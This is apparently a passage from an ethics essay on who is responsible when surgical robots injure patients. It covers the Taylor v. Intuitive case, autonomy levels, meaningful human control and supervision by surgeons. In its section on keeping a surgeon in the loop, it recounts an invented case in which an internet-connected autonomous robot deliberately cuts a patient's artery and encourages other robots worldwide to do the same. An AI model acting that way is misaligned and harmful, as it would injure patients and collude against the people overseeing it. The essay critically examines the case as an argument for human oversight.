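Taylor sued Bildsten, Bildsten's partner, their practice and the hospital, and later added Intuitive. His widow, Josette, continued the case after he died. Every defendant except Intuitive settled before the trial. The judge dismissed her other claims against the company, including one for a defective product, and left the jury to decide only whether Intuitive had given adequate warnings. A urologist testified for Intuitive that Bildsten had been negligent. The jury found for the company, concluding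 that it had not been negligent in warning or instructing Bildsten.

Josette Taylor appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital. Intuitive argued that warning the doctor was enough for the hospital too. It relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, under which the maker of a medical product can meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows both the product and the patient. The Court of Appeals rejected Taylor's argument by two votes to one.

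The Supreme Court disagreed in 2017 and sent the case back for a new trial. The state's product liability act requires adequate warnings "with the product", so the court concluded that the hospital, as the buyer, was entitled to them. It also reasoned that a doctor passes warnings on to patients but has no such role between a maker and a hospital. Hospitals also have their own duty to check that surgeons are competent, and they need to know a machine's risks to decide how much practice to require. Owens compared the hospital to an airline, which needs the aircraft's manual as much as its pilots do.

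The court also made such claims easier to win. The trial judge had used a negligence standard, which makes a company liable only if it was careless. The Supreme Court required strict liability, under which a maker can be liable for an inadequate warning even if it took reasonable care. Intuitive pointed to an exception for products that can't be made completely safe but are worth having anyway, such as the rabies vaccine. The court replied that the exception covers only products with proper warnings.

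The court still said that the evidence showed the surgeon, Bildsten, had been negligent despite very specific warnings. A new jury could therefore treat his negligence as a "superseding cause", a later failure that ends the liability of someone earlier in the chain of events. The verdict form also had space for the jury to divide fault by percentage.

Justice Madsen dissented, although she agreed that Intuitive had a duty to warn the hospital and that strict liability applied. In her view, the company owed this duty to the hospital, so only the hospital could sue over it. Taylor had already settled with the hospital over its part in approving the surgeon. In *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn*, the appellate lawyer Eric Miller (2017) called the ruling a "significant and unwarranted expansion" of the state's law.

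Madsen's argument is serious, because a duty to one party doesn't automatically give another the right to sue. But hospitals check surgeons for the sake of patients, so it would be odd if patients could never rely on the warning meant to protect them.

### What the court did and didn't consider

The court treated the da Vinci as a product and didn't ask whether it was an agent or whether it changed anyone's relationships. But to decide what the maker owed, it had to consider how the hospital handled the maker's warnings and how the surgeon used the hospital's permission. The simple rule about surgeons and makers leaves out the hospital, which brings them together.

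The Washington State Hospital Association sided with Intuitive, arguing that hospitals are not in the best position to decide which procedure a patient should have. That is true, but a hospital can still decide whether a surgeon's first unsupervised operation should be on one of the most difficult patients. Hospitals may also have had a practical reason to oppose a duty to warn them, since a hospital that has received a warning has less excuse for ignoring it.

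The case also shows how a lawsuit can leave out relevant claims and evidence. Taylor had argued at trial that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons, but the Supreme Court didn't consider this because his widow no longer pressed the claim. The trial judge excluded a list of 233 robotic procedures at Harrison, with notes on complications, because it could have confused the jury. This was reasonable, since jurors couldn't have told which complications were serious without an expert to explain the notes, but someone trying to prevent further injuries would want to start with that list.

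### Liability rules elsewhere

*Taylor* is binding only in Washington State, because product liability in the United States is mostly a matter of state law. A patient's ability to sue also depends on how the device reached the market. Under two US Supreme Court decisions, *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) and *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), patients can generally bring state claims over devices such as the da Vinci, which the FDA cleared as equivalent to older ones. Such claims are much harder to bring over devices that went through the FDA's full approval process, which requires more evidence. Makers of cleared devices may therefore face more lawsuits.

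The European Union adopted a new product liability directive in 2024, which covers products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, so a faulty tremor filter would count as a defect just as a broken cable would. When technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume one if the patient shows that it is likely.

These rules cover the machine and what its maker says about it, but not who should stand at the bedside or how much practice that person needs.

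### Sharing out duties in advance

On the relational view, an injury may come from a handover between two people, training, a confusing display or the schedule, even when everyone has done roughly what their job required. The people involved should therefore agree before the operation on who must do what, instead of looking for whoever was in charge after an injury.

The usual categories make causes such as miscommunication hard to find. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to the FDA from 2000 to 2013, in which about 62% of injuries involved a device malfunction. The analysis attributed 7.1% of problems to operator errors and 6.3% to poor positioning of the patient. Such reports are a weak guide to how often problems occur. If an assistant misunderstands the surgeon and removes the wrong instrument, someone will probably record it as an operator error, and the reason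 for the misunderstanding will be lost.

Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose three remedies. The first is a standard system for reporting accidents and malfunctions. The second is a "Robot Impact Assessment", a set of questions to answer before an operation, such as whether the support staff have enough training for the procedure and who must carry out each safety measure. The third is "Robo-Terms", standard terms that would divide responsibility among makers, hospitals and surgeons. The idea comes from the Incoterms of international trade, which specify whether the buyer or seller bears the risk at each stage of a shipment.

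The comparison with shipping is useful but incomplete. A crate is either on the ship or on the dock, so it is clear when the risk passes from seller to buyer, but a surgeon and an assistant often act at the same time during an operation. Tying the terms to levels of autonomy would not solve this, partly because experts classify the same machine differently. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues put the da Vinci at level 2, but it belongs at level 0 on the scale of Yang and colleagues. Terms that describe tasks, such as who checks an instrument before it comes out, would avoid that dispute.

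Siciliano and Tamburrini (2019), in *Ethics and robotics in the fourth industrial revolution*, state the general principle that people should share responsibility for a robot's activities fairly, both before and after any harm. Haltaufderheide and colleagues object that nobody has made clear what a fair division is. Part of the difficulty may be that blame and compensation need different standards. It seems fair to blame people in proportion to what they could have prevented, but whoever profits from the robot or can best insure against accidents can reasonably be asked to pay compensation, even if they could not have prevented the harm.

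### Responsibility gaps and meaningful human control

A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one can fairly be held responsible. This is different from a harm whose cause is merely hard to trace. Robot makers depend on suppliers, who depend on other suppliers, and after an accident each may blame the next. Someone may well be responsible in such a case, and better records would help to identify them. Not every blameless injury is a gap that needs filling, either. If a surgeon cuts a blood vessel that lies in an unusual place and that no scan could have shown, the patient has had bad luck.

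A jury can divide fault by percentage even if, as the idea of hybrid action suggests, it makes no sense to ask what percentage of an instrument's movement came from the robot. Fault depends on whether each party met its duties. The jury can ask whether the surgeon chose a suitable patient, whether the hospital required enough practice and whether the maker gave proper warnings, without separating the surgeon's hand movement from the effect of the tremor filter.

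"Meaningful human control" is the usual proposal for preventing responsibility gaps. The phrase comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where the campaign group Article 36 used it in 2013. To show that a human can be part of the process without deciding anything, the group gave the example of a person who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes on and knows nothing else about the target.

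In *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues (2019) apply the idea of meaningful human control to surgery. Surgeons need enough time and information to judge what the robot is doing, and they must be able to overrule it. At level 0, where the robot has no autonomy, the researchers think the machine's design already guarantees this, because surgeons can see whether scaling and tremor filtering produce the movement they intended and can correct it if not. The researchers conclude that no substantive problem of responsibility arises at this level.

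Level 1 requires more of the surgeon, because a robot that limits movement may act against what the surgeon consciously intends. The surgeon therefore needs a way to override the limit, and must watch more closely when software has learned where to draw it than when the surgeon drew it. Robots that carry out tasks by themselves raise harder versions of the same problem.

According to Siciliano and Tamburrini, this control should let people prevent or reduce harm, and make it possible to assign responsibility if harm happens anyway. The duties that come with it can also protect surgeons. Ficuciello and colleagues note that if a robot acting by itself injures someone, a surgeon who supervised it properly can show that they did so and may be able to shift the blame to others.

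Their conclusion about level 0 is right about the robot, but too hasty when applied to the whole operation. Bildsten had meaningful control of the da Vinci in their sense, but that didn't settle whether he should have been using it to operate on Taylor, or who had let him. Their standard also requires the surgeon to have enough information. At the console, much of that information comes from people at the bedside, as it did for the surgeon whose picture kept fogging until an assistant found a kinked tube. If the assistant misses a problem or doesn't mention it, the surgeon may lack meaningful control even though the robot is following every movement perfectly.

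### An invented case: a bleed during an instrument exchange

Suppose a surgeon is using a da Vinci robot to remove part of a woman's bowel. That morning, the staffing manager moved the usual bedside assistant to another room, and the replacement is assisting at her second robotic operation. The surgeon asks her to replace a grasper with scissors. She answers "ready" and pulls the grasper out while its jaws are still closed on tissue, and a vein tears.

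Blood covers the camera lens. The surgeon leaves the console and puts on a sterile gown while the team detaches the robot's arms, a step they have never practised together. He opens the abdomen and stops the bleeding seven minutes after it began. The patient needs a transfusion and two nights in intensive care, but recovers fully. The robot's log shows no faults, and the grasper followed the controls throughout.

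An investigator who takes the instrumental view would first check the log and clear the maker, then ask whether the surgeon had opened the jaws before requesting the exchange and whether he knew how inexperienced the assistant was. He hadn't opened them, and as leader of the team he was supervising her. The investigator would hold him mainly responsible and recommend more training for him and perhaps for her. The hospital might still have to pay.

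An investigator who takes the relational view would ask what "ready" meant. The surgeon may have thought the assistant had checked the jaws, when she meant only that her hand was on the instrument. She might have felt the tissue resist as she pulled, which he could not. The investigator would ask whether anyone had taught her what that resistance meant and whether she thought she was allowed to stop. The investigator would also question the manager who moved the usual assistant, whoever was responsible for emergency practice, and the maker, which could perhaps have made closed jaws easier to notice from the bedside.

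Different findings would lead the two investigators to hold different people to account:

| If the investigation finds that... | Instrumental view | Relational view |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The jaws failed to open on command | The maker | The maker, and the hospital if staff had reported the fault before |
| The surgeon forgot to open the jaws | The surgeon | The surgeon, and whoever set a routine with no second check |
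| The assistant pulled too early | The assistant, and the surgeon as her supervisor | The assistant if she had been taught to wait; otherwise mainly the hospital |
| The manager knew the replacement was a beginner | The surgeon, if he knew too and went ahead | The manager, and the surgeon if he knew too |
| The team had never practised detaching the arms | The surgeon, for starting without a prepared team | The hospital, for not providing time to practise |

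The contrast is sharper in the table than it would be in practice. An investigator who takes the instrumental view can still ask about staffing, and *Taylor* shows that courts already hold hospitals to duties of their own. The two investigators differ in when they would stop. The first can close the case after finding a person whose mistake explains the injury, while the second would keep investigating because retraining this surgeon would not help the next one who works with a beginner.

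But the second investigator also needs a reason to stop tracing causes. The manager's decision may have resulted from a staff shortage, the shortage from a budget, and the budget from an election. A sensible limit is to include only people who knew of the risk, or should have known, and could reasonably have reduced it. That would include the manager but not the voters.

The two views would really conflict if the surgeon had asked to wait for an experienced assistant and the manager had refused. The relational investigator would then move much of the blame to the manager. A strict defender of the instrumental view would say that the surgeon could still have declined to operate. That objection is fair for a planned operation, but much weaker if the bowel was blocked and the patient couldn't wait.

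### Does sharing responsibility let everyone escape it?

Critics worry that people who share responsibility will each refuse to accept it. In the invented case, the surgeon could blame the assistant, the assistant could blame her training, and the hospital could reply that the surgeon was in charge. *Taylor* gives some support to this worry. The patient had to wait while the maker's witness blamed the surgeon and the hospitals' association argued that hospitals were badly placed to make the decision.

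Supporters of shared responsibility can reply that the danger comes from vague duties. A rule such as "The team ensures safe instrument exchanges" assigns no one a specific task. A better rule would have the surgeon open the instrument's jaws and say so, and the assistant check the monitor and repeat that they are open before pulling the instrument out. If a vein then tears, it is easy to find out who skipped a step.

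They can also point out that blame, unlike damages, doesn't have to be divided. If a court awards a patient $300,000, the shares have to add up to that amount, but a surgeon and an assistant who each skipped a check that would have prevented the injury can both be fully to blame. The patient also doesn't have to wait for the parties to agree on their shares, since the law can let her collect the whole award from one of them, who then recovers the others' shares from them.

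Naming only the surgeon also risks blaming someone who had little control over what the robot did. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, studied several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage, and introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly place responsibility on someone who had little control over the system. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, while a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator.

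Bildsten is only a partial example. He controlled the choice of patient and made it against clear advice. But he had also met the company's and the hospital's requirements, which allowed a surgeon who had performed two robotic operations to work alone. Blaming him was justified, but if the blame had ended with him, the same requirements could have put another patient at risk.

In the invented case, the assistant may be the person most exposed to unfair blame. She was nearest to the patient and had her hand on the instrument, but she had the least say over how the operation was organised. A rule that the surgeon is always responsible would protect her, which is an advantage of the instrumental view.

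Its defenders can add that, unlike operators who happen to be at the controls when a system fails, surgeons recommend the operation, lead the team and accept authority over the patient's body on the condition that they are fit to use it. This justifies holding surgeons to a high standard in what they decide, but not blaming them for a staffing change they knew nothing about.

Much of the disagreement goes away if answering to the patient is treated as separate from being to blame. A patient needs one person who will explain what happened without sending her from office to office, and the surgeon is usually the right one, even when others are mainly at fault. In the invented case, the surgeon would tell the woman that a vein tore during an instrument change and that he should have opened the jaws first. The manager would still have to explain why a beginner was at the bedside.

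## Does the instrument view fail once robots act more on their own?

Having one surgeon answer to the patient is easiest to justify when that surgeon also moved the instruments. Haltaufderheide and colleagues accept that the instrumental view may suit devices with little functional autonomy, but write that "it becomes inadequate as device activity increases".

Autonomy and activity are different, however. De Togni and colleagues called the da Vinci "active" because it takes part so closely in the operation, although it decides nothing. If such activity is the problem, the instrumental view was already inadequate for the da Vinci. The more natural reading is that the view fails as machines choose more for themselves. That would make the claim a forecast, because the review excluded publications that dealt only with hypothetical machines.

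The instrument view could be "inadequate" and still be true. The reviewers mainly fear that people who think only about means and ends will overlook questions such as how a surgeon hands control to a machine and takes it back.

### What robots on the market do by themselves

Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, identified 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared between 2015 and December 2023, either as new machines or with new functions. They classified 42 as having level 1 autonomy, four as level 2, three as level 3 and none higher. Their scale has no level 0, so telemanipulators like the da Vinci count as level 1.

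The three robots at level 3 mill bone for artificial joints, position needles for prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. Software for the bone-milling robot, TSolution One, designs a plan for the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon reviews it. The robot then cuts the bone while the surgeon watches the tool and a monitor. So Science Friday's *A Robot Performed Surgery All By Itself* (2025) was wrong to state that a surgeon controls every movement of the robots used in American operations.

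Few of these robots used machine learning, in which software learns from examples instead of following rules that engineers wrote. Two makers had reported such functions to the FDA, to help steer the camera, take measurements and match the machine to the patient's position. Three other makers advertised artificial intelligence on their websites, but their FDA summaries didn't mention it. Lee and colleagues did not investigate why.

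This count is three years old, but *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a 2026 review, still uses the same percentages. It misleadingly gives stitching as an example of what level 3 robots can do, though none of the three stitches anything. It also reports that no clinical investigations had tested autonomous surgical AI on human patients as of January 2026.

For years, machines have carried out parts of operations on living patients by following programmed sequences. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, give laser eye surgery as an example. The surgeon sets the parameters and positions the eye, then supervises while the lasers cut a flap and reshape the cornea. In radiosurgery, a machine delivers a planned dose of radiation to a target in the brain.

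Gumbs and colleagues put both laser eye surgery and bone milling at level 4 because the machine, not the surgeon's hand, changes the tissue. Lee and colleagues put bone milling at level 3. Level 3 seems right for bone milling, because the levels are supposed to measure who decides as well as who moves, and a surgeon who has approved the plan for the bone has made the main decision.

### Learning robots in animal experiments

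The best-known experiment with a learning robot is SRT-H, which Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and the company Optosurgical reported in 2025. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, they recorded about 17 hours of people using a da Vinci on gallbladders from 34 pigs, then trained two models on the recordings. One model uses the camera image to select an instruction in ordinary words, such as "grab gallbladder", every three seconds. The other turns the instruction into about two seconds of movement.

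Kim and colleagues tested the system on eight sets of pig gallbladders and livers, which they had removed from the animals, according to Medical Brief. The robot completed all 17 clipping and cutting steps on all eight sets, correcting its own mistakes. The planning model was right about the next step 97% of the time and about whether a correction was needed 95% of the time, but about which correction to make only 70% of the time. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer.

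Eight successes out of eight is impressive but is little evidence that failures are rare. A robot that failed in three operations out of ten would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058). The test also used tissue outside the body, which doesn't bleed or move with the animal's breathing. The project's leader, Axel Krieger, told reporters that such robots "truly understand surgical procedures", which goes well beyond what this test could establish.

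A Korean team has since tested a learned system on live animals (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The team attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal on four rabbits. They trained software on the recordings and let it control two robotic arms in four other rabbits. The software removed the appendix in three of them, firing the electric cutting tool by itself. In the fourth, a safety mechanism stopped an arm that was in a bad position, and the team finished by hand. All four survived the following week.

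In this experiment, the surgeon placed the instruments, told the software which stage of the operation to perform, and could take over at any moment. Yee and colleagues had built a program to recognise the stage from the camera picture, but it agreed with the surgeon only about a quarter of the time. The software could make the movements but couldn't reliably identify the stage of the operation. Yee and colleagues don't claim that the system was fully autonomous.

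### The humanoid operations of July 2026

ABC News' *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time* (2026) gives the impression of a much bigger step toward autonomy. The captions say that surgeons guided the robots, but the article never explains that a surgeon controlled the instruments from a console. It also reports, citing the university, that two humanoid robots completed the second operation.

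*In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes two operations in which a small humanoid robot made by Unitree was used to remove the gallbladders of live pigs. One senior surgeon controlled the robot throughout, much as a surgeon controls a da Vinci. In the first operation only, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and tissue. A human assistant did most of the bedside work in both operations. The team placed the clips with ordinary keyhole instruments because no clip applier fitted the robot.

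The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to set up or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. In the second operation, some bile spilled and the liver bled a little, and the team dealt with both. The study tested whether a general-purpose humanoid robot could hold surgical tools well enough, not whether it could decide what to do with them.

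| System | What it operated on | What moved the instruments | What people did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TSolution One | Patients | Software following a plan | Reviewed the plan, watched the cutting |
| SRT-H | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Learned software | Loaded clips, changed tools |
| Korean appendix system | Four live rabbits | Learned software, in three of the four | Placed instruments, chose each stage, finished one operation by hand |
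| San Diego humanoid | Two live pigs | A surgeon's hands, through a console | Made every decision, placed the clips |

SRT-H used the arms of a da Vinci, a robot that surgeons control by hand. A surgeon could therefore control a future da Vinci for most of an operation and have it work autonomously for five minutes in the middle. If autonomy alone decided which ethical view fits, the right view would change twice during that operation, even though the people and the machine stayed the same.

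### Relations change even when the robot decides nothing

Most of the changes that fieldworkers saw in surgical teams, such as residents getting less practice and nurses taking on new duties, involved robots with almost no autonomy. If the relational view helps us understand these changes, it was useful long before any robot could act by itself.

*Humanoid Robots as First Assistants in Endoscopic Surgery* (Cho, Mangulabnan and colleagues, 2026) describes another example, in which a researcher wearing a headset controlled a humanoid robot that held the camera while a surgeon operated on a cadaver's sinuses. The robot made no decisions, but the surgeon and the researcher first had to agree on how to give directions. The surgeon also noticed that the camera sometimes pressed too hard on the tissue, which a human assistant would have felt. The robot's autonomy has little to do with whether a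 hospital should accept that risk in a live patient.

Greater autonomy doesn't always disturb relations between the people involved more. Laser eye surgery ranks high on the autonomy scale, yet patients and surgeons can sensibly describe the laser as a tool. It does a short, planned task that nobody used to do in the same way by hand, and the surgeon is there before, during and after. How much a machine changes relations probably depends more on whose work it takes over and what roles it leaves for everyone else than on how autonomous it is.

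Some autonomous functions could even reduce the need for people to adapt to machines. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, mostly by steering the camera. In some studies the software adapted to the surgeon, which is the opposite of Sullins's reverse adoption. It learned which camera view a particular surgeon preferred, and the surgeon's ratings improved. But matching surgeons' preferences was a common difficulty, and every test used simulations, models or tissue outside the body.

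The review's claim is too simple about robots with little autonomy. Even for them, the instrumental view may not be adequate, if an adequate view has to draw attention to everything that matters.

### A machine that acts alone can still be judged by its results

The claim is also too strong because weighing benefits against harms never depended on the robot being passive. Gumbs and colleagues point out that a pacemaker senses the heart, decides and acts for years with no doctor involved. It still makes sense to ask whether patients with pacemakers live longer.

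The main case for autonomous surgery is instrumental. In *At the cutting edge*, Khanna, Raison and colleagues (2025) describe the hoped-for benefits as better precision, fewer errors and improved outcomes. A patient would have a strong reason to want a machine that achieved these, whatever its effect on the surgeon's sense of purpose.

Autonomy does make good measurement more important. In simulations, Yee and colleagues found that some versions of their software copied the surgeon's recorded movements more closely but were more dangerous. As they let more of the image-reading model adapt to the recordings, the average error fell slightly, from 0.152 to 0.142, but the share of runs in which an instrument strained the entry point in the body wall rose from 6% to 69%. A regulator who checked only how well the software imitated a good surgeon would have chosen the most dangerous version.

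An average complication rate can also hide the risk of many patients being harmed at once. A surgeon's bad habit affects that surgeon's patients, while a software fault can affect every machine that runs it, perhaps on the same day after the same update. Two methods with equal complication rates in a trial could therefore carry very different risks of a disaster. Someone who weighs benefits against harms can take this risk into account, but it won't appear in a trial that ended before the update.

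One of the instrumental view's four claims, that the robot is passive, clearly fails for a machine that chooses its own movements. The claim about weighing benefits and harms still holds. The claims about control and responsibility are harder to judge, because the surgeon may still have both but in a different form.

### From operating to supervising

A surgeon operating a da Vinci robot notices a problem partly because their own movements cause it. When the instrument doesn't go where it should, or the tissue stretches too far, the surgeon is already correcting the movement. A surgeon supervising a more autonomous robot has to notice what the robot did, decide that it was a mistake, and then act.

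A stop button gives meaningful human control only if the surgeon has time to press it, and that time can be short. In the three completed rabbit operations, the software was in control for between 15 and 34 seconds and fired the cutting tool for three to five seconds. If a surgeon had needed two seconds to recognise an error and one to stop the tool, most of the cut would already have been made. These short times support the view of Haltaufderheide and colleagues that ethical analysis must consider time windows and overriding mechanisms.

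Engineers can give the surgeon more time to intervene by having the robot pause before any irreversible step. Yee and colleagues' system partly did this by requiring several conditions before the cutting tool fired, including closed jaws and an operator's safety switch. But every pause slows the operation, and a surgeon who has already approved 200 harmless steps may approve the next one without reading it.

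Surgeons may also have to justify overruling the machine more often, because it makes more of the choices. Suppose the software is about to clip a duct and the surgeon stops it, thinking it is the wrong duct. Even if the surgeon was right, nobody will know for certain what would have happened otherwise, and if the surgeon was wrong, the log shows that the surgeon caused a delay. A surgeon who lets the machine continue can say afterwards that it usually performs well. Deferring is therefore safer for the surgeon's career, even when it isn't safer for the patient.

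Hospitals could correct for this by treating a pause as normal. An unnecessary pause delays the operation by perhaps half a minute, while clipping the wrong duct can lead to major surgery. Because the possible harms are so unequal, a surgeon may be right to interrupt even if most of their interruptions prove unnecessary. Hospitals would therefore be mistaken to rank surgeons by how seldom they interrupt.

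Supervising also weakens the skill it depends on. Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite Sanniotis and Henneberg, who worry that neurosurgeons will lose the routine they need if a robot does the manual work, which would cause no harm until the robot was unavailable. Surgeons operating a da Vinci still practise deciding where to cut, but someone who mostly watches may lose some of that skill too.

Finally, the patient's question about who is operating no longer has a simple answer. Surgeons now have to explain to some patients that the robot doesn't work by itself, but a patient who believes that TSolution One will cut the bone is correct. An honest surgeon might say, "The robot will cut the bone, following a plan I've checked. I'll be watching and can stop it." If a company's staff drew up the plan or software proposed it, the surgeon should say that too.

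### Is an AI surgeon a colleague?

Patuzzo, Balistreri and colleagues (2023), in *Is a robot surgeon with AI the ideal surgeon?*, go much further than the 2025 review. They accept that today's robots follow the surgeon's commands, but argue that a future machine that operated intelligently and by itself would be a colleague and "not merely an instrument".

Patuzzo and colleagues begin with the objection that the robot seems like a scalpel because a surgeon decides whether to use it and when to stop. They reply that the head of a surgical team also decides whether to involve a human colleague. The AI surgeon would be intelligent, would cooperate, and would do the most demanding part of the work on the patient's body. They conclude that it is like a colleague, that a physician's colleague is like a physician, and that in the operating room it therefore *is* in effect a physician.

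The last steps of this argument are weak, because being able to do a colleague's work is only one part of being a colleague. A physician has also passed examinations, can lose a licence, owes duties to the patient and can be asked to explain a decision to the patient's family. A machine might perform the same surgery without any of this, and the fiduciary relationship that justifies a surgeon's authority depends on it.

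They also answer three fears patients might have. A machine can't feel for the patient, but surgeons try to set emotion aside while operating, and a machine could be programmed to be courteous. A machine might do something unpredictable or mishandle an emergency, but so might a person, and better machines may come to handle emergencies well. They conclude that an AI surgeon is "arguably superior".

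This is a reasonable reply to someone who demands perfection from machines alone, but it doesn't show that the machine would be better. Only trials could show that, and in 2023 no such machine existed to test. Patuzzo and colleagues also reject the word "instrument" but prefer the machine because it would be more precise and make fewer errors. They therefore drop the instrument view's claim that the robot is passive, but still weigh benefits and harms as that view does.

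They treat a human surgeon on standby mainly as reassurance for patients if machines turn out to handle complications better, which underrates the surgeon. Suppose that serious failures occur in 30 of every 1,000 operations by surgeons and 20 of every 1,000 by the robot. If a standby surgeon can rescue half of the robot's failures, the total falls to 10, so a surgeon who is worse than the robot still makes the operation safer. This is roughly what happened with the fourth rabbit. But if surgeons who only watch lose their skill and can rescue only one failure in ten, the total is 18, and the standby surgeon adds very little.

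### Keeping a surgeon in the loop

Jones and Bramstedt (2026), in *The Bot is Up!*, reach the opposite practical conclusion. A paediatric surgeon and a bioethicist at the drug company Roche, they start from the precautionary principle, "better safe than sorry", and propose three requirements under the name HOT-Bot:

- **Humane:** developers should build the robot for the patient's good, with safety, privacy and fairness designed in.
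- **Oversight:** a surgeon must always be able to correct, override or stop the robot, and remains ultimately accountable for the operation.
- **Transparency:** labels and consent forms should tell surgeons and patients what the AI does and what its limits are.

Jones and Bramstedt support the proposal with two invented cases. In one, a highly autonomous robot misses a treatable cancer next to where it is operating, while no surgeon is paying attention. Six months later the patient comes back with a much larger tumour. No one had told her that the robot used AI. In the other, a fully autonomous robot connected to the internet deliberately cuts a major artery and vein during a hernia repair and encourages other robots around the world to do the same, endangering more than 50,000 patients.

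The cancer case is a good example for consent but a weaker one for oversight, because human surgeons miss things too. It is impossible to tell whether the surgeon's absence did any harm without knowing how often a watching surgeon would have seen the tumour. The hernia case raises a realistic concern, though it sounds like science fiction. Even without a malicious robot, an ordinary software fault on networked machines could injure many people at once, and a surgeon beside each patient who could stop the machine would be a real protection.

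Their most practical suggestion is that developers build in a way for a robot to alert the surgeon when it finds something unexpected, since it could otherwise cut it out, ignore it or freeze. The sinus surgeon in Cho and colleagues' experiment asked for something similar, a warning before a fault and a controlled withdrawal from the patient. Features like these help a supervisor far more than a general duty to pay attention.

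Accountability is the harder problem. Jones and Bramstedt leave ultimate accountability with the surgeon, which gives the patient someone to turn to. But if the robot makes the decisions and the surgeon has three seconds to object, the surgeon could become what Elish called a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a machine they could barely influence. It would be fairer to hold the surgeon accountable for choosing the robot, checking its plan and responding to its warnings, and the maker accountable for what the robot did between those steps.

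They also say that the surgeon must stay in the loop only "for now", without saying what would have to change. One possible test is to compare operations the robot performs alone with those it performs under a supervisor. If the supervisor prevented no injuries, the safety argument for keeping one would fail. The patient might still want a person who had agreed to be responsible for her, and comparing complication rates wouldn't establish whether she was entitled to one.

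## Can the two views guide one decision together?

If supervising surgeons prevented no injuries, a hospital that looked only at complication rates would reassign them, while one that thought patients were entitled to a responsible person would keep them. Anyone who wants to use both views has to say what the hospital should do then.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues describe the instrumental and relational views as "complementary focal lenses". In their view, the two can overlap, and either may suit a situation better, depending on what someone wants to find out. They think that asking only what the robot really is would oversimplify matters, and they treat the choice between the views as a question of conceptual ethics.

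### What conceptual ethics asks

Conceptual ethics is the study of which concepts we ought to use, given what using them leads to. The philosophers Alexis Burgess and David Plunkett named the field in 2013. They meant "ethics" broadly, so a concept can be bad because it confuses people as well as because it wrongs someone. In the introduction to Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett's *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (2020), Herman Cappelen and Plunkett list four kinds of defect. They don't discuss surgery, but it is easy to find examples there:

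- Cognitive defects make people reason badly. A patient who hears "robot" may infer that the machine operates by itself.
- Moral or political defects undermine values, as "master" and "slave" arguably do.
- Theoretical defects hold back research. If an accident form offers only "device malfunction" and "operator error", nobody learns about misunderstandings between staff.
- Semantic defects leave a term with an incomplete or incoherent meaning. "Mediator" is at risk of this if nobody says what a robot mediates that a scalpel doesn't.

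Someone who finds a defect in a concept can accept it as it is, improve it, abandon it, or replace it for certain purposes. The lens proposal is closest to the last option because it uses "instrument" for some purposes and "mediator" for others.

Words affect how people think about surgical robots. In *Public Value of Medical Innovations*, Abrishami (2018) quotes a Dutch patient who found the word "robot" magical and thought it suggested that nothing could go wrong any more.

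A good reason to prefer a description is that it helps a particular audience notice something important or avoid a mistake, without implying anything false. Spillman and Sade (2014), in *I, Robotic Surgeon*, call robotic surgery a human endeavour that should follow the same principles of training and ethics as any other surgery. That description is useful when a hospital wants to relax its standards for an exciting machine. An investigator trying to explain a torn vein may do better with "mediator", which draws attention to what the surgeon couldn't feel. Making the surgeon look less guilty would be a bad reason to prefer "new player".

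Facts still limit the choice. The da Vinci X does not give the surgeon force feedback, and conceptual ethics could not justify telling a patient that it does.

The harder problem is that people already disagree about the ethical theories that give reasons for choosing a concept. *Virtues, Rights, or Consequences?* (2024) describes how people might choose concepts by appeal to good character, duties or results, and the difficulties of each approach. Someone who chooses a description of the robot purely for the results of using it is already weighing benefits against harms, as the instrumental view recommends, while someone who says that patients have a right to an accurate description has already accepted that more than results can matter. The original disagreement therefore recurs when people choose how to describe the robot. McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Normative standards and the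 epistemology of conceptual ethics*, argue more generally that conceptual ethics is itself an inquiry into what people ought to do, so turning to it may make philosophical questions harder to answer.

### Lenses don't rank what they show

A scan can show how far a tumour has spread, and a slide under a microscope can show how aggressive it is. A doctor should want both, but a frail man of 85 can't decide whether to have the operation from these results alone. He also has to decide how much risk he will accept for how much extra life.

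Calling the two views lenses does no harm when they recommend the same thing, such as training the bedside assistant properly, but it doesn't help a committee choose when they recommend different things, because the lenses identify considerations without weighing them. The literature already offered little help when principles conflict, and the two lenses don't fill that gap. Haltaufderheide and colleagues do, however, offer them as a way to start an analysis, and a committee that uses both will at least begin with a longer list of considerations.

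### Three ways to settle a conflict

One way to combine the two views is to measure changes in relations as further outcomes. This puts everything on one scale, makes claims about teamwork testable, and lets a hospital see what it is giving up.

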